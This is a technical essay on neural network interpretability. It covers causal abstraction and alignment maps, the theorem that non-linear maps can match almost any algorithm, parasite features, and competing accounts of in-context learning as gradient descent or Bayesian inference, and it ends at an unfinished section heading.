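In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that the simple mapping account of computation, which he had proposed in the 1960s, implies that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton. For example, a rock warming in the sun can count as running an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock gets warmer every minute, so over four minutes it passes through four different physical states, r1 to r4. If r1 and r3 count as A, and r2 and r4 count as B, the rock alternates between A and B, which is all the account requires. Grouping the physical states differently would turn the same four minutes into a different computation. John Searle made a similar point in 1992 about a wall, claiming that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the word processor WordStar.

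Philosophers call these triviality arguments because they aim to show that a standard for matching is so loose that every system meets it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sums up Putnam and Searle's view as the claim that the method a physical system uses to compute something is "in the eye of the beholder".

The rock's match has two obvious faults. Someone has to watch the rock before drawing up the map, so the map can't be used to predict what the rock would have done if it had started colder. And the whole rock stands for the whole automaton at each moment, so nothing inside the rock has to correspond to anything inside the computation. Chalmers addresses both faults by requiring that a system's parts match the computation's components and affect one another in the same pattern. To run the three-gate circuit under this requirement, a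 rock would need one part for gate 1, another for gate 2, and a third that responds to those two as gate 3 does, for every combination of values and not only the ones that happened to occur. A rock seems unlikely to have such parts.

The same requirements are more precise in causal abstraction, and neural networks, unlike rocks, have parts that could meet them. But in trained networks, including the one trained on the pairs task, researchers often find such parts only after re-expressing a layer's activations. Researchers can choose how to re-express them, which restores much of the freedom to match networks to algorithms that Chalmers had removed.

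### Training an alignment map

Researchers usually make this choice by distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and several colleagues published in 2024. It treats the alignment map φ as something to train:

1. Pick a layer of the network and decide how many coordinates will stand for each variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input up to that layer, and apply φ to both activation vectors. Since φ is invertible, this loses no information.
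3. In the base's vector, replace the coordinates that stand for the variable with the source's. Then undo φ and run the rest of the network.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and note its answer, y.
5. Adjust φ so that the network gives y a higher probability, and repeat with other pairs.

In symbols, training reduces

L = −Σ log p(y | base, swap),

where the sum runs over all the training swaps and p is the probability that the network gives to y after the swap. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on swaps that they kept out of training.

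The form of φ reflects an assumption about how the network stores information. If each variable has its own units, φ can leave the activations unchanged. Geiger and colleagues instead let φ rotate the activations, which suits a network that stores each variable along some direction in activation space. Most work on causal abstraction relies on this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis. But neural networks are non-linear, and there is evidence that some of them store some variables in curved or otherwise non-linear ways. Finding those variables requires a non-linear φ.

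One weakness of the procedure is that a flexible enough φ might learn to compute the algorithm itself, using the network for little more than storing the input and outputting the answer. This could happen because φ is trained on answers supplied by the algorithm, and the only test of success is whether the network's outputs match them.

### The theorem

Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a suitable φ exists for practically any network and algorithm. They make five assumptions:

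1. One can list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to set aside one unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
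5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the result the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, when their weights are random and rounding is ignored. The third assumption can fail because some language models have words in their vocabulary that no activation vector makes the top choice, though this seems to be rare in practice.

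The pairs network illustrates the idea of the proof. Its first layer gives some different inputs the same activations, which violates the second assumption. So suppose we add a fifth unit that computes x1 + 2x2 + 4x3 + 8x4 and connect it to nothing further along. It takes a different value, from 0 to 15, on each of the 16 inputs. We will call this value the input's number.

We can now build a map φ under which the rival circuit, whose first gate compares x1 with x3, matches the network. The map turns the activations for input number k into (k, k, k, k, k). Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so it determines the value of every variable in any algorithm run on that input. We assign the first coordinate to the rival's first gate. If the base is input 3 and the source is input 5, swapping that coordinate produces (5, 3, 3, 3, 3).

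No input leads to this combination, so we can choose which activations it becomes when we undo φ. We first work out what the rival circuit would answer after this swap. If it would answer "same", we choose the activations (0, 0, 0, 0, t), and if "different", we choose (1, 0, 0, 0, t). The network then gives the same answer as the rival, because its answer depends only on the first four units. To keep φ invertible, we use a new value of t each time, starting from 100. Once we have done this for all 240 ways to choose a base and a source that differ, swaps of the rival's first gate succeed 100 per cent of the time.

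The general proof does the same for endless lists of inputs. If the inputs can be listed, so can the swapped combinations. When one activation vector produces a certain answer, all the vectors close enough to it do too. Even a tiny region of such vectors contains more points than any list can hold, so there is always an unused vector for the next combination. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof works through the layers in order and uses the spare units to carry earlier values forward.

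In the pairs example, φ is a table of the rival's answers. The network contributes a label for each input and the ability to output "same" or "different". Sutter, Minder and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting. It still meets the conditions that ruled out the rock, because every variable has its own coordinate and the match holds under interventions that never occur by themselves. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's.

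### What flexible maps find in practice

That a map exists doesn't mean training will find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this on a version of the pairs task in which each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units to over 99 per cent accuracy, then tried to match it to three algorithms. The first is the three-gate circuit. The second computes whether the first pair matches and does everything else in one step. The third only copies the first object and does everything else in one step.

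Swapping individual units generally gave the lowest scores. With rotations, the first two algorithms scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With a non-linear map, a small invertible neural network, both scored close to 100 per cent in every layer. From the rotation scores alone, a researcher would naturally conclude that the network computes whether the pairs match in the early layers and has turned the result into something else by the third, but the scores with the non-linear map give no evidence of this.

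A non-linear map also reached over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights. The test swaps used new random inputs, so the map hadn't simply memorised its training examples.

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing, whichever kind of map the researchers used. This seems to contradict the theorem, so they looked for the reason. The network still contained information about the first object, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations. When they trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99 per cent of those right, but on the full training set of 1.28 million swaps it never got above 55 per cent. They concluded that the map was too small to store the complicated function the theorem requires.

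The distances between activations help explain why that function is so complicated. In the third layer, the activations for two inputs that agree on whether each pair matches can be as little as 0.0003 apart, while the closest activations for inputs that disagree are about 0.015 apart. The network produces nearly identical activations for inputs that differ only in which objects they contain. Some algorithms are therefore harder to impose on a given network than others, so a map of limited size can still be informative, though it is hard to know what limit to set.

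Another experiment is more damaging because the researchers knew in advance which algorithm the network used. The network sees three pairs of objects and must answer yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and answers yes if both checks succeed. The researchers trained a network to use the first algorithm by making interchange interventions during training and rewarding the outputs that this algorithm predicts. With rotations, the first algorithm scored about 100 per cent from the second layer on, and the other scored about 75. With a non-linear map, the difference almost vanished. When they trained a network to use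 the second algorithm instead, that algorithm scored about 100 with rotations and the first scored about 65, but both scored perfectly with the non-linear map.

### Untrained language models

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the same effect in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used a task in which the model has to predict a name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. If we replace this variable's value with the one from a sentence in which the giver was named first, the algorithm's answer changes from "Juana" to "Kristi".

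Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm still matched models of every size, though scores were somewhat lower for the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The match was perfect for untrained models of all four sizes. An untrained model scrambles its input but keeps all the information in it, so a trained map can recover the names, identify the giver, and produce activations that lead to the right name.

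The researchers also followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. The model began to master the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The researchers admit that this tempts them to trust linear maps, but they have no formal argument for doing so. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

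In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but used names that also appeared in the training sentences. The result was clearer when Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing. The non-linear map then failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. Linear maps also did reasonably well on the trained model. The researchers infer that generalisation should play a crucial part in this kind of analysis, and stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

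It is less clear how demanding the new cases have to be. The maps for small untrained networks still scored over 80 per cent when tested on new random inputs. Changing the names is a harder test because the map must work for a new kind of input.

This leaves researchers with the dilemma in the paper's title. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but a perfect score shows almost nothing if they allow any map. Researchers had already had a similar argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Critics pointed out that a powerful probe might learn to compute the variable on its own. Several people proposed ways to penalize a probe for its complexity, but none settled the argument.

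### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the loose definition. In their view, if the maps are unrestricted, a network that meets the assumptions really does implement every algorithm for its task. Their principled reason is that the theorem's maps meet Woodward's standard for every variable in the algorithm, and one can change any variable without changing the others. Anyone who rejects these maps as unnatural therefore has to appeal to something other than intervention and control.

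They deny that every implementation counts as an explanation. Their example is a relabelled version of the three-gate circuit. One part, D1, checks whether x1 and x2 match, just as gate 1 does. Another, D2, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D2. No part of this circuit computes whether x3 and x4 match, but one can still work this out, because x3 and x4 match exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. On the input (1,1,0,1), for instance, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so x3 and x4 don't match.

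This gives a one-to-one translation between the states of the two circuits, so the relabelled circuit implements the original. But forcing gate 1 to 0 in the original circuit changes the answer through gate 3, while forcing D1 to 0 in the relabelled circuit doesn't change the answer, because no other part depends on D1. To reproduce the effect of changing that one value in the original, one also has to rebuild part of the relabelled circuit, replacing the rule for D2 with one that outputs 1 when x3 and x4 differ.

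Geiger, Harding and Icard ask us to imagine a child who can solve the pairs task when the first pair is shapes and the second is smiling or frowning faces. If the child uses the three gates, we should expect success with shapes and arrows too, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, because the child only has to feed the arrows into the part that compares the second pair. If the child instead uses something like D2, which judges all four objects at once, we have no reason to expect this. The translation between the circuits is perfect on the original task, but it doesn't help us predict performance on the new one.

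They therefore want explanations to use maps that fit the way a system works, so that the algorithm can still be used to predict what the system does with inputs that nobody has tried. As evidence that this is possible, they cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model helped predict whether the model would get unusual versions of a task right. For example, one task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and an unusual version gave the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

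The experiment with new names supports this reply, since the map that failed was the one for the untrained model. But if every large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, then saying that a network implements a certain algorithm adds nothing to saying that it solves the task. The interesting claim is then that the algorithm explains the network's behaviour, and Geiger, Harding and Icard say that this depends partly on what people want to know. They also expect the right limits on maps to differ between kinds of system and task, so they offer no general rule for choosing them in advance.

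### Are linear maps safe?

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that using only linear maps doesn't reliably avoid the problem, even though the theorem needs a highly non-linear one. A parasite feature arises when an alignment map joins two unrelated directions in a network's activation space. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and shifting the activations along the other changes the output. The map turns a difference along the first direction into a shift along the second.

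Suppose that a layer of a language model contains a unit g, which records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−3) or a woman (3), and a unit n, which records whether it is singular (−1) or plural (1). The model writes "is" when n is below 0 and "are" when it is above 0. The unit g has no effect on anything. Now rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are (g + n)/√2 and (n − g)/√2. If we replace the first of these with its value from a source sentence and rotate back, the new value of n is

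n = (n_base + n_source + g_source − g_base)/2.

Suppose the base sentence is about a man, the source sentence is about a woman, and n is −1 in both. The new n is (−1 − 1 + 3 + 3)/2 = 2, and the model writes "are". If both sentences are about men, n stays at −1 and the model writes "is". The swaps make it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb, even though gender has no effect on what this model writes.

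This works for a pure rotation only because the gender signal is stronger than the number signal. If g were −1 or 1, the new n would be exactly 0. A general linear map removes this limitation, and the reason is easiest to see from a formula that Sutter, Yao and colleagues derive. When h is the layer's activation vector and a linear map assigns one coordinate to the variable, every swap has the form

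h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w.

The swap takes the difference between the source and the base along the direction r, and adds that multiple of w to the base. For a rotation, r and w are the same, but for other linear maps they can differ as long as r · w = 1. So r can be the pure gender direction, while w is the gender direction plus any amount of the number direction. If gender (g) is coded as −1 or 1, including one unit of the number direction in w is enough for a swap that changes g from −1 to 1 to also move number (n) from −1 to 1.

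Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever the two groups of inputs are well enough separated. Suppose that, along r, each group lies at least D from the centre, on opposite sides, and is no more than s wide. Along the direction that controls the output, suppose that no activation is further than M from the centre, that the output changes once an activation passes a threshold T on either side, and that no activation lies within a distance G of a threshold. The condition is then

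(M + T)/2D < G/s.

The left side is the smallest push by the map, per unit of difference along r, that always changes the output when the base and the source belong to different groups. The right side is the largest push, per unit of the same difference, that never changes the output when they belong to the same group. The condition does not require the two directions to be related. A similar result holds for pure rotations, under stricter conditions.

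### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

To test whether this happens in real models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps that are only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the whole activation vector and then apply a linear function to two of the resulting coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the researchers looked for a feature that would make the model use singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women. No competent model of English works like this, but they found a map under which swaps strongly pushed the model towards this pattern. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

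The other experiment tested a feature that a researcher might seriously propose. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does so too, then replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, gets over 99 per cent of such sums right. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry in this model using rotations, but something that behaved just like it turned up with the slightly more flexible maps.

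Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that it isn't the carry. They plotted the two coordinates and moved the activations to many points to see how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. When they did the same for real subject-verb agreement, singular sentences lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural sentences in the region that produces plural ones.

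They also deleted the two coordinates, and the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.12 per cent on average, so the two the map found matter slightly more than random ones but are far from essential. This evidence is limited, because language models can sometimes make up for missing parts.

In the most convincing test, the researchers trained maps to make the same difference between sums change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10 as a carry does. Each map succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Nobody thinks the model contains a carry worth 7, yet the method finds one, so its success with 10 is poor evidence for a carry worth 10. The model may still represent the carry in some other, perhaps non-linear, way.

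### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a narrower version of the problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. It arises when a direction combines two others, one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that would affect the output but normally stays the same for all the inputs. They argued that swaps along the combined direction are misleading because they rely on activity that the rest of the network ignores.

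Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this isn't a fault in itself. A network could store a variable along a direction that later layers only partly use. In the example with g and n, an earlier layer might always encode "plural" as an increase in both units, even though the verb depends on n alone. A swap along the diagonal would then be faithful to the model, even though it changes a unit that has no effect. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement isn't simply between supporters and opponents of causal abstraction.

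Sutter, Yao and colleagues respond by changing the criterion. They call a feature parasitic when its two directions are causally unrelated in the model's normal operation, whether or not the later layers ignore one of them. This fits the case of gender and verbs well. But they concede that they can't define "causally unrelated" exactly, and offer only conditions they believe are usually sufficient, such as the two directions standing for unrelated things in the training data. That condition doesn't help with addition, where the carry and the tens digit are related, so the researchers needed the other tests.

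Parasite features also complicate the proposal to judge maps by testing them on new cases. In another experiment with Llama, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used short reviews and trained a map to make a review's topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called it positive or negative. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, the swaps still made the target label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map generalised, but only as a tool for changing the model's answers. The proposed algorithm would fail to predict the model's answers to ordinary reviews, because the model judges a review by its adjectives. Comparing predictions with ordinary answers would not help to test the algorithm for the carry in addition, since it predicts the correct sum and the model nearly always gives it.

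## Does a proved equivalence explain what a trained model does?

Parasite features can arise because researchers train a map until the match works. A proof that a network's equations are identical to those of a known procedure avoids this problem because it uses no trained map. The best-known such proof concerns in-context learning, in which a language model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with an unlabeled review. In late 2022 several research groups proposed that a model labels the last review by running gradient descent on the others. Gradient descent is the method used to train neural networks, and theorists have studied it for decades, so the proposal would explain a surprising ability by a familiar method.

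### One step of gradient descent

The proof uses a simpler task than labelling reviews. The prompt contains N examples, each a vector x_i with a number y_i, and the model has to predict the number that goes with a new vector x_q, the query. Suppose we do this by fitting a linear rule, y = w·x. The loss is the mean of half the squared errors:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)².

One step of gradient descent from w = 0, with learning rate η, gives

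w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i,

so the prediction for the query is (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_q).

Transformers represent each piece of their input, called a token, as a vector. An attention layer updates a token's vector using the other tokens. It computes a key k_i and a value v_i from each of them, and a vector q from the token it is updating. The dot product k_i·q measures how relevant token i is. Normally a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the sum of the values weighted by them. If we leave out softmax, the output is Σ v_i (k_i·q).

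This already looks like the prediction from gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) found weights that make the two identical. Each token holds one example, x_i together with y_i. The key is x_i, the value is −y_i, and q is x_q. The layer multiplies its output by η/N and adds the result to the empty slot where the query's answer belongs. Flipping the sign gives the prediction. If gradient descent starts from some other rule w₀, the value becomes w₀·x_i − y_i, the error of w₀ on example i.

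Suppose the examples are x = (1,0) with y = 2, and x = (0,1) with y = −1. The query is (1,1) and the learning rate is 1. Gradient descent gives w = ½[2(1,0) − 1(0,1)] = (1, −0.5), so the prediction is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the attention layer, the dot product of the query with each example is 1, and the values are −2 and 1. Their sum is −1, half of that is −0.5, and changing the sign gives 0.5.

The rule that fits both examples exactly is w = (2, −1), which predicts 1, so a single step gets halfway to that prediction. The two calculations agree because y_i(x_i·x_q) equals (y_i x_i)·x_q. Gradient descent first combines the examples into w and then applies w to the query. The attention layer compares the query with each example and then adds up the results, without ever computing w.

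### What small trained networks learn

The proof shows that some weights make an attention layer imitate gradient descent, but not that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single attention layer without softmax on randomly generated regression problems, mostly with ten examples of ten numbers each. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the learning rate that worked best on average. The two made almost the same predictions on 10,000 new problems.

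Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so the researchers also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. After correcting for an arbitrary scaling factor, they found a close match. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer that worked just as well. This is stronger evidence than any of the scores for alignment maps, because the proof specifies in advance what each weight matrix should look like.

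The match also predicts how the layer fails. A learning rate that suits small inputs is too high for large ones. If we triple the inputs above and keep the same rule, the examples become (3,0) with y = 6 and (0,3) with y = −3. One step now gives w = (9, −4.5), far past the correct (2, −1). When the researchers gave the trained layer larger inputs than it had seen in training, its errors grew as gradient descent's did.

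Deeper networks fit gradient descent less well. Networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of steps of ordinary gradient descent. They matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps so that learning proceeds more evenly in different directions. But to match the five-layer network, the researchers had to tune ten additional numbers, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones no longer worked. With softmax restored, networks still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

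Later theory explains why training favours such weights. In 2023, Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues proved that the best possible weights for a simplified attention layer carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the layer multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix that reflects the kinds of problem it was trained on. Ott (2025) summarises this result in *Context Collapse*, then studies a network whose two layers share the same weights, on problems with two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples in the prompt, the best weights only rescale the gradient. With 15 or more, they also rotate it, so the step no longer follows the direction of steepest descent. We can still call this a form of gradient descent, but we can infer less from that name about what the network will do.

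### From regression to language models

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the much broader claim that an ordinary language model implicitly fine-tunes itself when it reads examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model's weights on new data.

They also began by dropping softmax. The layer's output is then a sum over all the tokens, which one can split into the tokens of the examples and the rest of the prompt:

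output = W₀q + Σ v_i (k_i·q) = (W₀ + ΔW)q.

W₀ comes from the rest of the prompt, and ΔW is the sum of the matrices v_i k_iᵀ over the examples. A gradient descent step on a linear layer also adds a sum of such matrices, each the outer product of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the values v_i as gradients.

This derivation doesn't require the values to be errors, though. Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that make them errors, but in a language model, training determines what the values are. The equation has the form of a weight update, but it doesn't identify a loss that the update reduces.

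The case therefore rests on the experiments. Dai and colleagues used two language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned a copy on the same examples. To keep the comparison close, they trained on each example once, in the same order as in the prompt, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values.

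In one comparison they took the test items that fine-tuning had corrected and counted how many the model also got right with examples in its prompt. The average was about 86 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. But in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning overall, so some of this overlap would be expected anyway. On SST2, a set of sentences to label as positive or negative, the smaller model scored 70.5 per cent without examples, 73.9 after fine-tuning and 92.7 with examples in its prompt. With those examples it got 92 per cent of the items that fine-tuning had corrected, which is no higher than its accuracy on the whole dataset. On four of the six datasets the figure was higher than the overall accuracy, but this may be because items that a little fine-tuning can correct are easy.

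They also measured how the examples and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer, then computed the cosine similarity between the two changes. This is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.186 for the smaller model, compared with about 0 for randomly generated changes.

### Noise and untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in that measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to length 1 before computing the changes. Suppose a layer's output without examples is z, and adding separate random noise r and r′ gives two new outputs, z + r and z + r′. The two changes are unrelated, so their similarity should be about 0.

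But suppose that z has length 1 and each noise vector has length √3. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to z, so both new outputs have length 2. After rescaling, the changes are

(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2.

Both now contain −z/2, and their cosine similarity is 0.25. This figure depends on the amount of noise, and noise of the same length as z gives about 0.15. Dai and colleagues' average of 0.186 lies between these values. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on the smaller model without rescaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

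They then repeated the analysis on untrained models. A language model with random weights can't learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity it shows can't come from a learned form of gradient descent. The table gives the similarity of the changes for five of the datasets, for the layers' outputs and for their attention maps, which record how relevant each token is to the last token.

| Compared | Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
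|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Outputs | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention maps | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention maps | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On outputs, the trained model clearly did better only on CB. On attention maps, it did better on three datasets, and on SST5 by a wide margin, so training may produce some similarity that the architecture alone doesn't. But most of these numbers are low for two processes that are supposed to be the same.

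The direction in which information flows also gives a reason to doubt the broad claim. When a model reads a prompt, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, so the examples can change what layer 3 does only through layers 1 and 2. In fine-tuning, the error moves backwards from the model's output, so the update to layer 3 depends on every layer after it, and a single pass through the model can't reproduce that dependence.

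Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent without this problem, in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention maps. They describe the results as mixed and suspect that side effects, such as larger updates, explain part of the improvement.

### The order of the examples

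In the worked example, swapping the two examples changes nothing, because both calculations only add them up. But a language model's answers can depend heavily on the order of the examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, use this as an argument against the equivalence, because if two procedures are the same, a change of order must affect both in the same way.

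Deutch and colleagues reply that the difference disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. But Shen and colleagues also tested methods that depend on order. They gave LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, eight examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably more when the examples were in the prompt than when the researchers used these methods to fine-tune it on them.

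They then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning the whole model, and with fine-tuning one matrix in a middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested a hidden regression model might be. No version of fine-tuning matched in-context learning. For example, in-context learning and fine-tuning shared fewer of their ten most probable next tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. After fine-tuning on eight news articles, the model labelled topics with 42 per cent accuracy, and it needed 512 articles to reach 69 per cent. The researchers couldn't test every part of the model that might contain a hidden learner, and they conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

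Their objection that the real matrices are far less sparse than the construction's is less persuasive, because the sparsity depends on how a model stores x and y. The construction would make more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key matrix 0 for a model of LLaMA's size, but the same calculation would need matrices with hardly any zeros if the model stored x and y along rotated directions.

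Shen and colleagues usefully separate two hypotheses that others had treated as one. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. This has been proved for linear regression, and small networks trained only on that task do learn such weights. The second is that any language model trained on ordinary text learns from its prompt by gradient descent, whatever the task. The evidence is against this, at least if it means that the model fine-tunes itself. Deutch and colleagues add that "gradient descent" has different meanings in the two literatures. Von Oswald and colleagues use it for a step that improves a small linear rule, while Dai and colleagues use it for a step that changes the language model itself.

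A more modest claim might still be true of language models, for instance that some layers do something like regression on some tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### An identity that holds for every network

More recent proofs need fewer assumptions. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, keep softmax and allow any prompt and any weights. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query without the examples, and a′ its output with them. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight matrix W. If a isn't zero, one can always remove the examples and get the same result by changing W to W + ΔW, where

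ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/|a|².

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this. Since aᵀa = |a|², the result is W(a′ − a), which is exactly what was missing. In a ten-layer transformer, calculations with and without the examples agreed to about one part in a million.

The identity is exact because it assumes little more than that a suitable matrix can turn one vector into another. It holds even for untrained networks and for prompts that contain no task. The matrix ΔW also depends on the query, so in general no single update captures what the examples contribute. Dherin and colleagues say that the model never performs this update and that the two calculations merely give the same output.

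They also show that adding the examples one by one produces a series of updates that can be written as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this form is purely algebraic. Any change can be written this way. For example, changing a number w from 5 to 8 is one step of gradient descent on the loss −3w with learning rate 1.

The identity can't explain why some networks learn in context and others don't, since it is true of both. Measurements of the updates are more informative because they could have come out differently. Dherin and colleagues compared attention with a recurrent layer of similar size, which typically learns less well from a prompt. With attention, each new example changed ΔW less than the one before, while the recurrent layer's updates never converged. In small regression models, the updates also reduced the error much as real fine-tuning did and pointed in similar directions.

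*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) starts from a version of the gradient-descent identity that includes softmax, in which the layer's output is the sum of one term from the examples and one from the rest of the prompt. The usual reading treats the rest of the prompt as the initial weights and the examples as the update. Li and colleagues swap these roles and interpret the examples' term as the result of knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Both readings fit the same equation, so the equation alone doesn't establish which is right.

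### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A rival approach treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On this view, the model starts with probabilities for different tasks, updates them using the examples, and predicts accordingly. In 2022, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a version in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested a more detailed version on small transformers trained from scratch. In one setting, each training problem used one of D fixed linear rules. There are two natural ways to solve a new problem. A memorising predictor assumes that the rule is one of the D from training and averages their predictions, weighted by how well each rule fits the examples. A generalising predictor assumes that the rule could be any that the researchers might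 have drawn.

Networks trained on few rules came to behave like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many like the generalising one. In between, networks often generalised at first and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Memorising gives lower errors in training, but it is more complex because it requires storing every rule. They predict that a network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, and that the memorising predictor's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with

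s = γN^(1−α)ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2.

Here N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. As training continues, the first term grows and the network moves towards memorising.

The researchers had to fit only three numbers, α, β and γ, to the networks' behaviour. The formula then accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions in the regression setting, including under conditions not used for fitting. It did about as well in two other settings. It also predicted that the time before a network starts to memorise grows faster than the number of rules, and the experiments mostly confirmed this.

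Wurgaft and colleagues did all this without looking at the weights. They explain which predictions a network will make and why training favours them, but not how the network computes them. Their account therefore needn't conflict with gradient descent, which could be how a network carries out the inference.

In the worked example, Bayesian inference gives the same result as gradient descent if each component of w has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise in the y values also has a variance of 1. Both methods then give w = (1, −0.5) and predict 0.5. Other examples can tell them apart. If the prompt instead contains x = (1,0) with y = 2 twice, one step of gradient descent predicts 2 for the query (1,1), while Bayesian inference predicts 4/3.

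Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning should be called Bayesian. Some call the generalising predictor non-Bayesian, because the ideal solution for a network that has seen only D rules is to memorise them. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that the ideal solution depends on the assumptions, and that generalising can be the best choice for a learner that prefers simple solutions. A weakness of this answer is that suitable assumptions can make a great many behaviours look optimal. Their account is convincing because three fitted numbers predict so many results. They note that their settings allow only two serious candidates, and that they tested the formula only on the kinds of sequence the networks had trained on.

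### Very wide networks

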